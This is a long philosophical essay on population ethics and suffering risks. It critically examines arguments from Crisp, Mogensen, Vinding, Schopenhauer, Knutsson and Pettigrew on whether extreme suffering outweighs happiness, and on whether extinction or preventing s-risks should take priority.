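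Another response is to deny that enough lousy lives can always outweigh good ones, a premise Mogensen questions. Perhaps some human lives are so good, in their meaning or autonomy, that no number of lousy lives could outweigh them. Mogensen notes that this would help anyone who wants to call the present world good. About 20 billion chickens and perhaps 10,000 trillion ants are alive at any time, and if their lives are slightly bad, then on the premise he questions they could easily outweigh everything else. This response seems more attractive than the classical utilitarian's, at least for people who already believe that a great human life differs in kind from a pleasant one.

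Vinding would rather accept the conclusion, but he disputes how objectionable it is. Someone who believes that happiness never outweighs a tortured life can also believe that murder, violated rights or thwarted wishes are comparably bad, in which case a violent extinction might be worse than survival. If humanity died out because everyone freely chose not to have children, he doubts that this would be bad at all. Many readers will disagree, and he gives them more reason to question their intuition than to abandon it. He argues more convincingly that the verdict on extinction also depends on what would happen otherwise. If humanity is likely to abolish suffering throughout nature soon, human extinction could be a disaster by the standard of preventing tortured lives.

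### Where forecasts come back in

Vinding's example shows that much of this debate doesn't depend on predictions. Mogensen's premises cover all possible populations, including ones that will never exist, and involve no probabilities. The same is true of the comparisons behind the argument from urgency, the complaint about compensation and the judgement about Zeke. Someone who learned that the next billion years would be blissful would have no reason to change her mind about any of them. But to get from Mogensen's conclusion to a verdict on extinction, she also has to predict that some future people will have tortured lives if humanity survives, and that fewer will if it doesn't. Mogensen observes that she could set the threshold so low that she isn't sure anyone's life will ever be that bad.

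The arguments don't all support such strong views. Urgency by itself might justify only a higher weight, and under Chappell's weaker asymmetry, preventing bad lives matters more than creating good ones, but by an unspecified amount. People persuaded only this far hold weak views, which are compatible with almost any set of priorities. For example, two people could both read Mayerfeld and decide to give suffering 10 times the weight of happiness. If one expects 50 units of happiness for every unit of suffering, she will think the future is well worth having, while the other, who expects only 5, will think it is worse than nothing. They agree about how much suffering matters and would reach the same conclusion if they shared a forecast.

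## If no good can outweigh the worst suffering, is that pessimism?

Someone who thinks no amount of happiness could make up for the worst suffering won't be reassured by a forecast of more happiness. The Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp calls people who judge the future this way pessimists, and in *Pessimism about the future* he argues that their view is reasonable.

### The asteroid

Crisp imagines a huge asteroid heading for Earth. If it hits, it will immediately destroy all sentient life and release gases that prevent such life from ever evolving again. This would be bad for everyone whose remaining life would have been good, and good for anyone who had only agony ahead. It would also prevent a vast number of future lives, some good and some bad. Crisp asks whether the collision would be bad overall. At first, he counts only pleasure and pain, and asks us to set aside our partiality for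 ourselves and those close to us.

Optimists, in Crisp's sense, think the collision would be very bad overall, while pessimists think it would be good overall, at least as far as Earth's history is concerned. Agnostics think the comparison may be too unclear or imprecise to settle. His example of an agnostic is Philo, a character in David Hume's dialogues on religion, who says nobody could add up the pains and pleasures of all people and animals.

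Crisp takes an argument for optimism from Derek Parfit, who pointed out that sentient beings may have billions of years ahead of them and may eventually eradicate suffering. Crisp's case for pessimism doesn't dispute the forecast this argument depends on. He claims only that pessimism is at least as reasonable as optimism or agnosticism, not that it is true. This is easier to defend, but it gives less support to acting on pessimism, because a person who found all three views equally reasonable would have no better grounds for becoming a pessimist than for remaining agnostic.

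### An hour of torture

The argument relies on what philosophers call discontinuities in value, where no amount of one thing can outweigh a certain amount of another. Someone influenced by John Stuart Mill might say that reading a Jane Austen novel is worth more than any number of glasses of lemonade on a hot day. Some people would say that a year of agony is worse than any number of years of pain from a hangnail. If there can be such gaps between two goods or between two bads, Crisp sees no reason to rule out a gap between something bad and everything good. He thinks this kind of gap may even be more plausible, because pleasure and pain are so different.

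The future will contain billions of hours of extreme agony, but such large numbers are hard to judge. Crisp therefore looks for the smallest amount of suffering that could plausibly be too bad for any good to outweigh, and settles on one hour of torture by electric shock. One survivor compared it to having every bone in the body broken at once. The victim also feels terror, humiliation and despair, and may pass out several times, only for the torturers to wake him and continue. Crisp finds it as reasonable to say that no amount of pleasure could counterbalance this hour as to say that some amount could. He calls the first claim the T-discontinuity, and thinks it remains reasonable if we add friendship, knowledge, achievement, great art and natural beauty to the good side.

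Our descendants might enjoy pleasures we can't imagine, and perhaps these could make up for an hour of torture. Crisp replies that they might also suffer in ways we can't imagine, so the two possibilities cancel out. But this doesn't fully protect his claim that nothing could make up for the hour. If some possible pleasure could, the claim is false, even if worse torture is also possible. The pessimist would then have to argue that nothing could make up for the worse torture, and would need to forecast whether anybody will suffer it.

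Crisp also mentions the reverse possibility, that an experience could be so good that it outweighs any amount of badness. Nobody can consistently accept both claims, because a world that contained both the torture and the wonderful experience would then be both bad and good overall. He finds the claim about torture more plausible, but says there may be good arguments for an optimism based on the other claim, and that this optimism would be no less reasonable than his pessimism.

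In *Would extinction be so bad?*, a short *New Statesman* article, Crisp (2021) borrows a test from the philosopher C. I. Lewis. To judge an outcome, we imagine living through all the experiences it contains. Crisp says that if God offered him every pain and pleasure that will ever occur if life goes on, he wouldn't be eager to accept. The test favours the optimist in one way, because the person who suffers also gets all the happiness. Anyone who still refuses can't just be objecting to one person suffering for another's pleasure. But people might also refuse out of fear, and nobody can really imagine living through the lives of everyone still to come, who could number a quadrillion by one estimate Crisp cites.

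### From hangnail pain to torture

The best-known objection to discontinuities is that they require a sudden jump. A series of hours could run from an hour of hangnail pain to an hour of torture, with each hour very slightly worse than the one before. Some finite amount of good can make up for the first hour, but no amount can make up for the last. So it seems there must be two neighbouring hours, perhaps differing by only a few volts in one of the shocks, where some finite amount of good can make up for the first but no amount can make up for the second. Ord made much the same objection to threshold views.

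Crisp takes his first reply from the philosopher James Griffin, who compared a life of enjoying Dutch paintings with a life of any length spent enjoying kitsch. We might give up some years of the better Dutch paintings for more years of slightly worse ones, but we wouldn't accept losing the appreciation of beauty altogether. Likewise, hangnail pain isn't agonizing, but the pain becomes agony as we move along the series. The gap in value then corresponds to a real difference in the quality of the experience.

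His second reply is that we don't need to know exactly where this happens. We can tell that a man with a smooth head is bald and a man with thick hair isn't, without knowing how many hairs mark the boundary. Similarly, we can tell that an hour of torture is agonizing and an hour of hangnail pain isn't.

The comparison with baldness shows that a blurred boundary is no reason to doubt the clear cases, but it doesn't explain why so much should depend on the boundary. A man who becomes bald by losing one more hair looks the same as before. But if one hour of pain feels almost identical to another, it is hard to believe that a trillion happy lives could more than make up for the first while no number could make up for the second.

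A pessimist can make the jump less surprising by supposing that the amount of good required grows without limit as pain approaches agony. Suppose agony begins at 1 on a scale of pain, and an hour at level *x* requires 1/(1 − *x*) happy lives to counterbalance it. An hour at 0.9 then requires ten lives, an hour at 0.99 requires a hundred, and an hour at 0.999999, just below agony, already requires a million. *Clarifying lexical thresholds* (Vinding, 2020) recommends describing such views in terms of how bad an experience feels instead of how strong the stimulus is. This is sensible because a few extra volts might make a big difference to the pain.

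The spectrum problem still counts against Crisp's view. But many people who aren't pessimists face a similar problem, because they think that no number of years with a hangnail could be as bad as a year of agony.

### Torture one second at a time

Suppose you can either die painlessly now or endure an hour of torture and then live happily for as long as you like. Crisp thinks it would be reasonable to choose death. Now suppose the torture is spread across a very long and happy life, for example as one second a year for 3,600 years. Choosing death to avoid those seconds looks like a clear mistake. This suggests that people who choose death in the first case are thinking too much about the hour of torture and too little about the happiness that follows.

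Crisp first replies that the objector may be mistaken. If no amount of happiness can make up for the hour, then no amount can make up for the scattered seconds either, and people who find them acceptable are thinking about a single second rather than the total. But if some amount of happiness could make up for one scattered second, then 3,600 times that amount should make up for all of them. So the pessimist has to claim either that not even ten thousand years of happiness could make up for one second of torture, or that separate goods and bads don't add up like this, and few people would find either claim easy to accept.

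His second reply is that torture involves more than physical pain. A victim also dreads the next few minutes, and we can only grasp how bad that is by imagining a stretch of time. This reply is better because a pessimist who develops it can agree that the scattered seconds are less bad than the hour. She then has to give up the first reply, which treats them as equally bad.

She also has to say how long the torture must last. Crisp admits this is hard to say and stipulates an hour, but a series of episodes lasting from one second to an hour would bring back the spectrum problem. And if dread, humiliation and despair are essential, the view may not apply to minds too simple to feel them. Many victims in s-risk scenarios, such as small wild animals or suffering subroutines, might feel terrible pain without dreading what comes next. To include them, a pessimist would have to argue that raw pain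 can be bad enough by itself.

### Who can judge?

Most people who think about these cases have never experienced torture. Jacobo Timerman, who survived torture in Argentina, often wondered how to convey the pain and always concluded that he couldn't. The nineteenth-century writer Harriet Martineau, who suffered excruciating pain from a tumour, couldn't recall the sensation once it had gone.

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates says that philosophers are the best judges of different pleasures because they have experienced both their own and other people's. Crisp suggests that torture victims are better judges of torture for the same reason, and that they may be more likely than other people to accept the T-discontinuity. He acknowledges that nobody has tested this.

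But a survey of victims might not settle much. Someone being tortured would probably give up anything to make it stop, but terror makes it hard to judge the value of a whole life. Survivors have experienced both torture and life after it, but they may have forgotten how bad the pain was, and Crisp notes that people tend to care less about suffering once it is behind them. Our ignorance of torture should make optimists less confident, but by itself it supports agnosticism at least as much as pessimism.

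### Why a better forecast makes so little difference

In a footnote, Crisp observes that pessimistic judgements like his let us avoid many practical questions about the probabilities of different outcomes. Someone who gives suffering a finite weight has to estimate how much happiness and suffering there will be, but Crisp's pessimist only has to predict that somebody will be tortured for an hour.

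That prediction would be very hard to reject. Suppose torture became so rare that each year there was only a one in a thousand chance of anyone on Earth suffering an hour of it. Over 10,000 years, the chance of it happening at least once would still be above 99.99 per cent. Even Parfit's hopeful future would probably contain some torture before people eradicated suffering. So the pessimist could expect billions of years of bliss and only one hour of torture, and still conclude that it would be better if the asteroid hit.

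Her pessimism is therefore a judgement about value, which van der Lugt would call value-oriented rather than future-oriented. She is a pessimist only because of what she believes about the moral importance of severe suffering, so it makes little sense to ask whether she cares about such suffering because of her pessimism or because of her moral views.

Other definitions of pessimism lead to slightly different answers. Simmons, in *Schopenhauer's Pessimism*, defines it as the view that existence is worse than non-existence, which clearly fits Crisp's pessimist. Prescott (2012), in *What Pessimism Is*, describes it as a stance made up of attitudes, commitments and intentions, including the belief that the bad prevails over the good in outcomes the pessimist is personally invested in. By that definition, a philosopher who accepted the T-discontinuity but didn't care what happened wouldn't be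 a pessimist, but someone who had devoted her life to preventing torture could be one, partly because of her commitment.

The Swedish philosopher Lars Bergström reaches the same verdict on the future in another way. In his 1978 essay *The consequences of pessimism*, he derives pessimism from what he calls the norm of the weight of evil. He thinks the number of people doesn't matter much as long as everyone is happy, but the more people suffer, the worse it is. He adds that pessimism could still hold even if this norm were wrong. But a pessimist who rejected it would have to rely much more on a forecast, like Ben's that suffering will exceed happiness.

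Probabilities matter again when it isn't certain that anyone will suffer. Mogensen mentions the philosopher Michael Huemer's objection that views like this lead to absurd conclusions about risk. Driving to a concert carries a tiny chance of causing a crash that leaves somebody in agony for an hour. If no amount of enjoyment could justify any such chance, nobody should ever drive to a concert. If we may ignore small enough chances, the pessimist has to say how small they must be and then estimate them.

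This hardly affects her verdict on the asteroid, because some torture is practically certain if life continues. It matters much more when she decides what to do about s-risks. Like an absolute negative utilitarian, she still needs an ordinary forecast to choose between helping prisoners now and preventing a future catastrophe.

### Schopenhauer and James

Arthur Schopenhauer made a similar argument in the second volume of *The World as Will and Representation*. He thought it pointless to argue whether the world contains more good or more evil, because the mere existence of evil settles the matter. In his view, the happiness of thousands doesn't undo one person's anguish and death. He said he would have reached the same conclusion if there were a hundred times less evil in the world, so his argument relies even less than Crisp's on estimates of how much people suffer.

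Scholars disagree about why Schopenhauer thought that good could never compensate for evil. According to the standard interpretation, he believed that pleasure is only the end of some pain or want, and so has no value of its own. Simmons, in *A Thousand Pleasures are Not Worth a Single Pain*, objects that this would be a bad argument, since people savour good food and enjoy waking up to beautiful music. He thinks Schopenhauer meant that a pleasure can compensate for a pain only if the same person experiences both at the same time, so a woman in pain today gets no more compensation from her own happiness next year than from a stranger's.

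Simmons reconstructs the argument as follows. A life is worth living only if it contains no uncompensated evils. Every life contains some, such as the pain of a teething baby who feels no pleasure at the time, so no life is worth living.

In *The Standard Interpretation of Schopenhauer's Compensation Argument for Pessimism*, Bather Woods defends a variant of the older reading. He thinks that pleasures can have some value for Schopenhauer, but not the kind that could compensate for anything bad. If all good things are only the ending of bad ones, he argues, then nothing in life can compensate for the bad, just as a thief doesn't compensate society by ceasing to steal.

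Both readings require stronger assumptions than Crisp's argument does. Simmons's version applies to a baby's hunger as well as to torture, because it requires separate compensation for every evil in a life. It seems more reasonable to ask whether the life as a whole is good, and many people would say that theirs is, even though nothing made up for the pain of teething. Crisp can agree with them. He can also accept that pleasure is good in itself and that ordinary pains are often worth bearing, because he makes an exception only for agony.

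Simmons also considers the objection that parents gladly suffer for their children and seem to be compensated by the children's happiness. He replies that parents accept this suffering for the sake of the child, whereas a baby in pain isn't trying to achieve anything. Torture victims don't usually suffer for the sake of anyone's later happiness either, so the example of devoted parents is no objection to Crisp.

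Crisp also quotes William James's example of the lost soul, but it gives him less support. James used the example in *The Moral Philosopher and the Moral Life* to argue that some of our moral feelings don't come from experience of consequences. He found it hideous to enjoy happiness that depends on another's torture after deliberately accepting that bargain. Someone could share his revulsion and still think that a world with all that happiness and one lost soul is better than no world. Mogensen objects to drawing conclusions about value from Omelas for a similar reason.

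Crisp's own example avoids this difficulty. In it, you can prevent a world that would contain many billions of excruciating lives and many billions of very good ones, and the happy people wouldn't be using the miserable ones to get what they want. But a person could choose to prevent that world just because it would have so many victims. Her choice would show that she gives suffering a lot of weight, but not that she thinks a single hour of torture could outweigh everything good.

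### Would a pessimist end the world?

If it would be better for the asteroid to hit, then someone who could deflect it seems to have a reason not to. Crisp accepts this. He argues that even people who believe in special duties to friends and family could reasonably hold that we must sometimes sacrifice the interests of those close to us to prevent terrible harm to strangers. He adds that justice may count against deflection, because the benefits would come with great suffering for innocent people. The argument from justice isn't very convincing, because a woman who saves a town from a flood isn't responsible for assaults that its inhabitants later commit, even if she could have predicted that some would happen.

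Many philosophers think a view with such implications must be wrong. *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson, 2019) traces the objection to the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius. He raised it in 1955, three years before R. N. Smart's reply to Popper, against his own view that no good can counterbalance certain evils. The objection also applies to Crisp's pessimist if she believes we should always bring about the best outcome.

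Knutsson replies that traditional utilitarianism has equally objectionable implications. It too would approve of painlessly killing everyone if the future would otherwise contain more suffering than happiness. It would even approve of killing everyone in a paradise free of suffering if the killer could replace them with beings whose total well-being was slightly greater. He thinks this is worse than what negative utilitarianism implies, because killing to prevent something terrible is generally less objectionable than killing to create more happiness.

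J. J. C. Smart wrote that a classical utilitarian could favour destroying the world only if he were a pessimist like Schopenhauer, who thought that sentient beings are mostly more miserable than happy. Knutsson points out that a classical utilitarian could favour destroying even a very happy population if its replacements would be happier still. Crisp's pessimist can approve of the same act with almost no forecast, whereas a classical utilitarian would need one.

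Knutsson's reply removes one reason for preferring traditional utilitarianism to negative utilitarianism, and he claims no more than that. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to kill innocent people can argue that both theories are mistaken.

The pessimist can defend herself better by appealing to limits on what we may do. Her view, like Mogensen's conclusion, only ranks outcomes, so she can believe that extinction would be a good thing and also that nobody may kill people to bring it about. Mogensen adds that we may have strong reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on how good different populations are, citing the philosophers Samuel Scheffler and Johann Frick. Häyry's *Exit Duty Generator* (2023) builds a limit into a revised negative utilitarianism that counts people's need for autonomy as well as their need not to suffer. This revised theory calls for a fuller ethical analysis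 whenever meeting some people's needs would frustrate other people's.

A ban on killing doesn't settle what to do about the asteroid, because a person who fails to deflect it doesn't kill anyone. The pessimist would also need a duty to rescue the billions of people now alive. Most people who believe in moral limits would accept such a duty, and it would give her a good reason to deflect the asteroid. But she would still have to regard the result as worse than the collision.

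Crisp responds that a principle isn't mistaken merely because its implications seem wrong to us. We might recoil from extinction because we are used to the world as it is, or because of an unthinking prejudice in favour of beings like ourselves. These are fair reasons for caution. But his case for pessimism also depends on an intuition that nothing could counterbalance an hour of torture. If we should distrust our horror of extinction, we need some reason to trust our judgement about torture more.

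He also describes a puzzle that he thinks counts somewhat against pessimism. If pessimism is true and advanced civilisations tend to discover the moral truth, it is odd that none of them has destroyed us.

### Protecting life for different reasons

The abstract of *Pessimism about the future*, as published in *Midwest Studies in Philosophy*, concludes that pessimists may agree with optimists that sentient life on Earth should be protected, "but for quite different reasons". It doesn't give those reasons.

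The accepted manuscript has a different emphasis. Crisp observes that there are probably a great many sentient beings on other planets, and that we can't yet do anything about their suffering. He suggests that the most meaningful lives we could live might involve developing the means to destroy sentient life elsewhere, perhaps with the self-directed "berserker probes" of science fiction. He again says he isn't advocating this, only claiming that it isn't unreasonable.

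The abstract and the manuscript are compatible if the pessimist wants to save life on Earth because only a surviving civilisation could stop suffering elsewhere. This may well be what the abstract means. She would then have a reason to deflect the asteroid, but it wouldn't answer the original objection. She would be saving life on Earth in order to destroy life on other planets, and people who were horrified by her indifference to Earth's survival are unlikely to find that more acceptable.

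She could have a less alarming reason for protecting humanity. Survivors might relieve suffering on other planets instead of destroying life there, or they might abolish suffering on Earth, as Vinding suggests. But they might also make things much worse. Crisp warns in a footnote that developing berserker probes would increase the risk of astronomical suffering through the development of AI. The pessimist can judge that the collision would be good for Earth's history without much of a forecast, but she needs one to decide whether saving humanity would reduce suffering in the universe as a whole.

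## Can the concern rest on neither a bleak forecast nor extra weight on suffering?

Crisp's pessimist gives torture special moral importance, and Ben worries because he expects more suffering than happiness. Someone who shares neither view could still want to prevent s-risks, since almost everyone thinks suffering is bad, other things being equal. In *S-risks*, the text of a talk to effective altruists, Daniel (2017) claims that all plausible value systems agree on this, which gives everyone some reason to prevent suffering on a vast scale.

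The premise doesn't show how strong that reason is. It applies only to outcomes that are the same except for their suffering, so even someone who would accept a thousand units of suffering to gain one unit of happiness could agree with it. Daniel imagines a universe that is one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. He thinks all plausible views would value preventing the suffering, but many people would find it more important to ensure that a flourishing future comes about at all.

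The size of the disaster isn't enough reason to work on preventing s-risks either. Daniel warns against arguing that we should prevent s-risks simply because they are the worst risks. They are the worst in how many beings they would affect and how badly, but trying to prevent them would make no sense if nobody could do anything about them.

Baumann puts the chance of an s-risk at no less than one in a thousand, according to Rozas's (2023) review of his book *Avoiding the Worst*. Baumann argues that with stakes this large, any plausible way of multiplying values by probabilities makes preventing the worst outcomes one of our most important priorities. But a classical utilitarian must apply the same calculation to very good futures. Suppose she gives an s-risk a one in a thousand chance, and gives a one in ten chance to a future with as much happiness as the s-risk contains suffering. The good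 future then counts for a hundred times as much, so she needs some further reason to put s-risks first.

### Neglectedness and tractability

One such reason is that few people work on s-risks. Suppose that each doubling of the money spent on a problem solves the same share of it. One more dollar then does good in proportion to the problem's importance divided by the money already going to it. If preventing extinction is ten times as important as preventing s-risks but receives a hundred times as much money, the next dollar does ten times as much good on s-risks. In the earlier comparison between *f* and *g*, neglect means that a given sum can remove a larger share of the suffering.

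In an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Althaus and Gloor explain why people might neglect s-risks even if they are important. Preventing extinction also protects ourselves and our families, so it appeals to self-interest as well as altruism. The victims of s-risks would mostly live in the distant future, and many would have unusual or small minds that arouse little empathy. The Center for Reducing Suffering now works on s-risks too, so the essay, last edited in 2019, is out of date in calling the Center on Long-Term Risk the only organisation focused mainly on them. Daniel thinks that parts of AI safety and AI policy already reduce s-risks too, but that disaster shelters and protection against pandemics mostly don't.

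Neglect alone isn't enough reason to work on s-risks, because people may neglect a problem when they can't find anything useful to do about it. Althaus and Gloor therefore also argue that s-risks may be easier to reduce. Creating vast happiness without vast suffering requires a great deal of control over the future, while avoiding whole classes of very bad outcomes could be easier.

An outcome may be easy to avoid because it was already unlikely, and then there is little to gain by trying. Keeping a dart out of one corner of the board is easier than hitting the centre, but a player who already misses that corner 99 times in 100 can improve by at most one throw in a hundred. The comparison also favours preventing s-risks only over trying to bring about a very good future. Preventing extinction also means avoiding a bad outcome, so the argument gives no reason to think it is harder than preventing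 s-risks.

Another difficulty, which Kruus raised, is predicting the distant future. Rozas reports that Baumann accepts this, and also accepts that later people trying to shape the future could undo whatever we achieve. Baumann replies that pioneering work in such a neglected area is still very likely to help. This seems too optimistic, because early researchers may find good ideas that others have missed, but later and more powerful people could still undo the results.

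Some efforts might even make things worse. For example, Baumann wants people to care about all sentient beings but thinks promoting this could backfire by encouraging conflict. Rozas considers such a backfire much less plausible than a large benefit. Vinding thinks humanity as a whole could either increase or reduce s-risks, as in Tomasik's comparison with aliens.

Daniel claims only that reducing s-risks is "at least minimally tractable", which is enough to justify research. In principle, reducing s-risks could also be the best use of the next dollar for a classical utilitarian who expects a good future, if the work is neglected and tractable enough. But she would need better evidence than anyone has yet produced that her dollar would help, and her reason to give would weaken as other donors joined her.

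### Uncertainty about morality

A person may also be unsure how much suffering matters. The Center's essay recommends handling this with a moral parliament, an imaginary assembly in which each moral theory has seats in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true.

Suppose she gives classical utilitarianism a 60 per cent chance of being right, a suffering-focused view 30 per cent, and a view that favours people alive today 10 per cent. If a hundred delegates represent these views in proportion and control a budget of $1,000, a simple majority vote would let the sixty classical utilitarians spend everything on preventing extinction. If the delegates bargain instead, the thirty suffering-focused delegates can trade their votes on other questions for, say, $300 of work on s-risks. So she might spend a substantial part of her money on s-risks even though the theory she finds most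 likely gives suffering no extra weight.

The extra weight on suffering still comes in indirectly, since the thirty delegates have seats only because she thinks their view might be correct. If she became certain of classical utilitarianism, they would lose those seats. The Center on Long-Term Risk's beginner's guide argues that s-risk reduction is an especially robust cause because it is the top priority on several plausible views and important on many others. This is a good reason to include it among her projects, but it could come first only if she found suffering-focused views quite likely, or if the other delegates cared about it nearly as much as the thirty do.

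Averaging the theories is an alternative to the parliament, but the same moral uncertainty can then support a strong priority for suffering or almost none, depending on how we compare the theories' units. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the right moral weight on suffering is 1 and a 10 per cent chance that it is 100. If a unit of happiness has the same value under both theories, preventing a unit of suffering is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9 units of happiness on average. If instead preventing a unit of suffering has the same value under both, a unit of happiness is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.901 of that value on average, and the weight on suffering is only 1/0.901, or about 1.1.

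Greaves and Ord find in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* that, as the number of lives at stake grows, averaging also increasingly favours the choices of the total view, which adds up everyone's welfare, and of critical-level views, which count only how far each life is above or below some fixed level. This happens even if someone thinks these theories are unlikely, because much more is at stake in a vast population under them than under their rivals. The total view counts miserable lives as well as happy ones, so whether it puts survival first depends on how good the future is expected to be. For someone who expects a very good future, it probably will, and the suffering-focused theories might have much less influence than they would in the parliament.

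### Cooperation between people who disagree

Even people who are certain of their values have to deal with others who are certain of different ones. Althaus and Gloor argue that everyone working on s-risks should compromise with people who want humanity to have a cosmic future. They also think moral uncertainty gives even people with suffering-focused values a reason to welcome some efforts to keep humanity's options open.

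Suppose one group works against extinction and another works against s-risks. Each group values its own programme at 100 and the other's at nothing. Each can adjust its programme so that it values the new version at 98 and the other group values it at 30. If both do this, each ends up with 128 instead of 100. The group working on extinction now does something about s-risks without expecting them to happen or changing its view of how much suffering matters.

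Each group would do even better, getting 130, if the other adjusted its programme while it kept its own unchanged. So the bargain depends on trust or on a way to check what the other side does. Some measures avoid this problem because both sides already want them. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering, extinction*, suggests helping the victims of wars of aggression in ways that also make them better able to defend themselves. This would relieve suffering now and might discourage future wars, which could threaten humanity's survival or lead to s-risks.

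Cooperation gives people good reason to support measures against s-risks that take few resources. But it can't be the original source of the concern, because there would be nothing to bargain over if nobody wanted to prevent s-risks for some other reason. It is also unlikely to make s-risks a top priority for someone, unless she agrees to specialise in them as her share of the work.

### Aversion to risk

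Attitudes to risk can have a much larger effect. Suppose a birdwatcher would rather be sure of seeing 35 new species than have an even chance of seeing 100 or none. She turns down the gamble even though it offers 50 on average and each new species would give her as much pleasure as the last. She wants to avoid seeing none, and many people would find her choice reasonable.

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, applies this attitude to humanity's future. He starts from assumptions that favor preventing extinction. He measures value as a classical utilitarian would, except that he counts only humans, and he assumes that a long happy future is a hundred times more likely than a long miserable one. He models four possible futures and values each in years of extraordinarily happy human life.

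| Future | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 1 in 100,000 | 10<sup>19</sup> |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | about 99 in 100 | 10<sup>11</sup> |
| Extinction within a century | 1 in 100 | 10<sup>4</sup> |
| Long and miserable | 1 in 10 million | −10<sup>19</sup> |

Donors can pay to make extinction slightly less likely or slightly more likely, or they can leave things as they are. A change in the chance of extinction moves the chances of the other three futures in the opposite direction, each in proportion to its size. Making extinction less likely therefore adds a little to the chance of the miserable future and a hundred times as much to the chance of the happy one. Anyone who maximises expected value should pay to make extinction less likely.

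Pettigrew replaces expected value with a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak. Instead of weighting an outcome by its probability, she takes the chance of doing at least that well and the chance of doing better, transforms both with a function *R*, and subtracts:

weight = *R*(chance of doing at least this well) − *R*(chance of doing better).

If *R*(*x*) = *x*, an outcome's weight is its probability. If *R*(*x*) = *x*<sup>1.5</sup>, which describes the birdwatcher, bad outcomes get more weight than their probability and good ones get less. The long happy future has a weight of 0.00001<sup>1.5</sup>, or about 3 in 100 million. The long miserable future has a weight of 1 − 0.9999999<sup>1.5</sup>, or about 15 in 100 million. The miserable future is a hundred times less likely than the happy one but has almost five times the weight.

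Preventing extinction then does more harm through the miserable future than good through the happy one, and under Pettigrew's theory, a donor who is at least slightly more risk-averse than the birdwatcher should hasten extinction. He also suggests that morality may require us to use the combined risk attitudes of everyone our choice affects, perhaps giving extra influence to the cautious. Because most populations are risk-averse, even a donor who likes risk should then reach the same conclusion. Pettigrew expects many readers to take this to refute his starting moral assumptions, and he doesn't say what we should conclude.

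*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (Kowalczyk and Venkatesh 2024) replies to the last step that we usually have little reason to adopt other people's risk attitudes. Pettigrew describes a lead hiker deciding whether to keep climbing in bad weather when some of the people on his rope would rather turn back. The leader should probably descend, but Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think this is because he shouldn't expose people to serious harm without their consent. They point out that we may give someone a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash without first asking how she feels about risk.

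Future people raise another problem, because our choices affect which of them will exist. For example, a couple might be choosing between having a child now and having a different child later. The first child would be equally likely to have a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up cautious. The second would certainly have a reasonably good life, but would grow up to love risk. Whichever child they have, that child's attitude to risk implies that they should have chosen the other, because a cautious person would reject the gamble of having the first child and a risk-lover would accept it.

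These are good reasons not to impose caution on everyone, but a donor may still be cautious herself. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that she should then work directly against the causes of a miserable future, such as permanent totalitarianism or war. If she can reduce the chance of that future by the same amount either way, it is better to make good futures more likely than to make extinction more likely, whatever her attitude to risk. Trying to hasten extinction would probably also require wars or other disasters that make a miserable future more likely.

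This turns Pettigrew's argument into one for preventing s-risks. In his model, the birdwatcher should value a one per cent cut in the chance of the miserable future about three times as much as a one per cent increase in the chance of the happy one. Someone who is neutral about risk should value the cut only a hundredth as much as the increase. So risk aversion could justify making s-risks a top priority for someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally and thinks a miserable future is very unlikely. She would still need a way to reduce that chance, and a reason to accept Buchak's theory despite what it implies about extinction.

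Caution about risk is also different from giving suffering extra weight, as Kowalczyk and Venkatesh show with another example. There is a 30 per cent chance that civilisations here and on a nearby planet all become dystopias, and a 70 per cent chance that they all become utopias. Humanity can die out now or later. If it waits, it has an even chance of becoming able to prevent civilisation on the other planet before it dies out. Waiting halves the chance of a dystopia there, from 30 per cent to 15, so someone who only wanted to avoid suffering would wait. But it also halves the chance of a utopia, from 70 per cent to 35. If a utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and extinction 0, and *R*(*x*) = *x*<sup>2</sup>, the risk-weighted value of dying out now is −2 and that of waiting is −15.5. A risk-averse person would therefore prefer to die out now, although this leaves twice the chance of a dystopia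 on the other planet.

### Imposing risks on people who haven't agreed to them

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh explain the hiker's duty by the lack of consent, and Knutsson makes consent central to his analysis of s-risks. He thinks that imposing a risk is especially hard to justify when the possible harm is extreme, the person exposed hasn't consented, and someone else gets the benefit. It is even harder to justify if the benefit is pure, meaning it doesn't reduce anything bad. For example, we may drive a little less carefully than usual to get an injured person to hospital before her pain becomes chronic, but we shouldn't put pedestrians at the same risk just to give someone a more intense pleasure.

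Settling space to create vast numbers of happy people seems to have all these features. Future people can't consent, and some of them might suffer more intensely than anyone can today. The happy people also wouldn't be the ones who took the risk. The good and bad futures would differ so much that they would probably contain different people, so the victims in the bad one would never have had a chance of the happiness in the good one. Knutsson concludes that people who want to prevent extinction or create happiness should generally choose measures that also reduce the risk of severe suffering on a large scale, or at least don't increase it.

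Knutsson isn't neutral about suffering, though he doesn't apply a general moral theory such as utilitarianism. He cites with approval a theory of risk that gives harms extra moral weight, and he doubts that anything has positive value. His point about pure benefits also treats relieving pain as more important than adding pleasure. But his points about consent and about who benefits don't require giving suffering extra weight. Someone could weigh a stranger's pain and her own pleasure equally and still think it wrong to gamble with the stranger's life for her own gain, even at good odds.

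The argument applies less clearly to preventing extinction. A doctor who stops a pandemic makes it possible for future people to exist, but it seems odd to say that she exposes them to torture. Parents also create people who can't consent and who might suffer terribly. If having children is usually acceptable, the lack of consent can't be decisive by itself, and we need to know how large a risk is too large.

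The argument works best as a limit on our own projects. It gives anyone planning to settle space a strong reason to take precautions against s-risks, however much happiness she expects. It doesn't show that a person with no part in such projects should prioritise s-risks over malaria. Knutsson recognises that critics can still say something else should come first, even though reducing s-risks needn't impose risks on anyone.

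### What most people seem to value

Vinding argues that ordinary moral views already favour preventing the worst outcomes. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, he relies mainly on 2022 studies by Lucius Caviola and colleagues. In one study, Americans compared civilisations that would last for millions of years and differed only in size. They generally preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but this preference weakened as the numbers grew, and on average they preferred one billion happy people to ten billion. They preferred the smaller of two unhappy populations in every comparison, and more strongly as the numbers grew.

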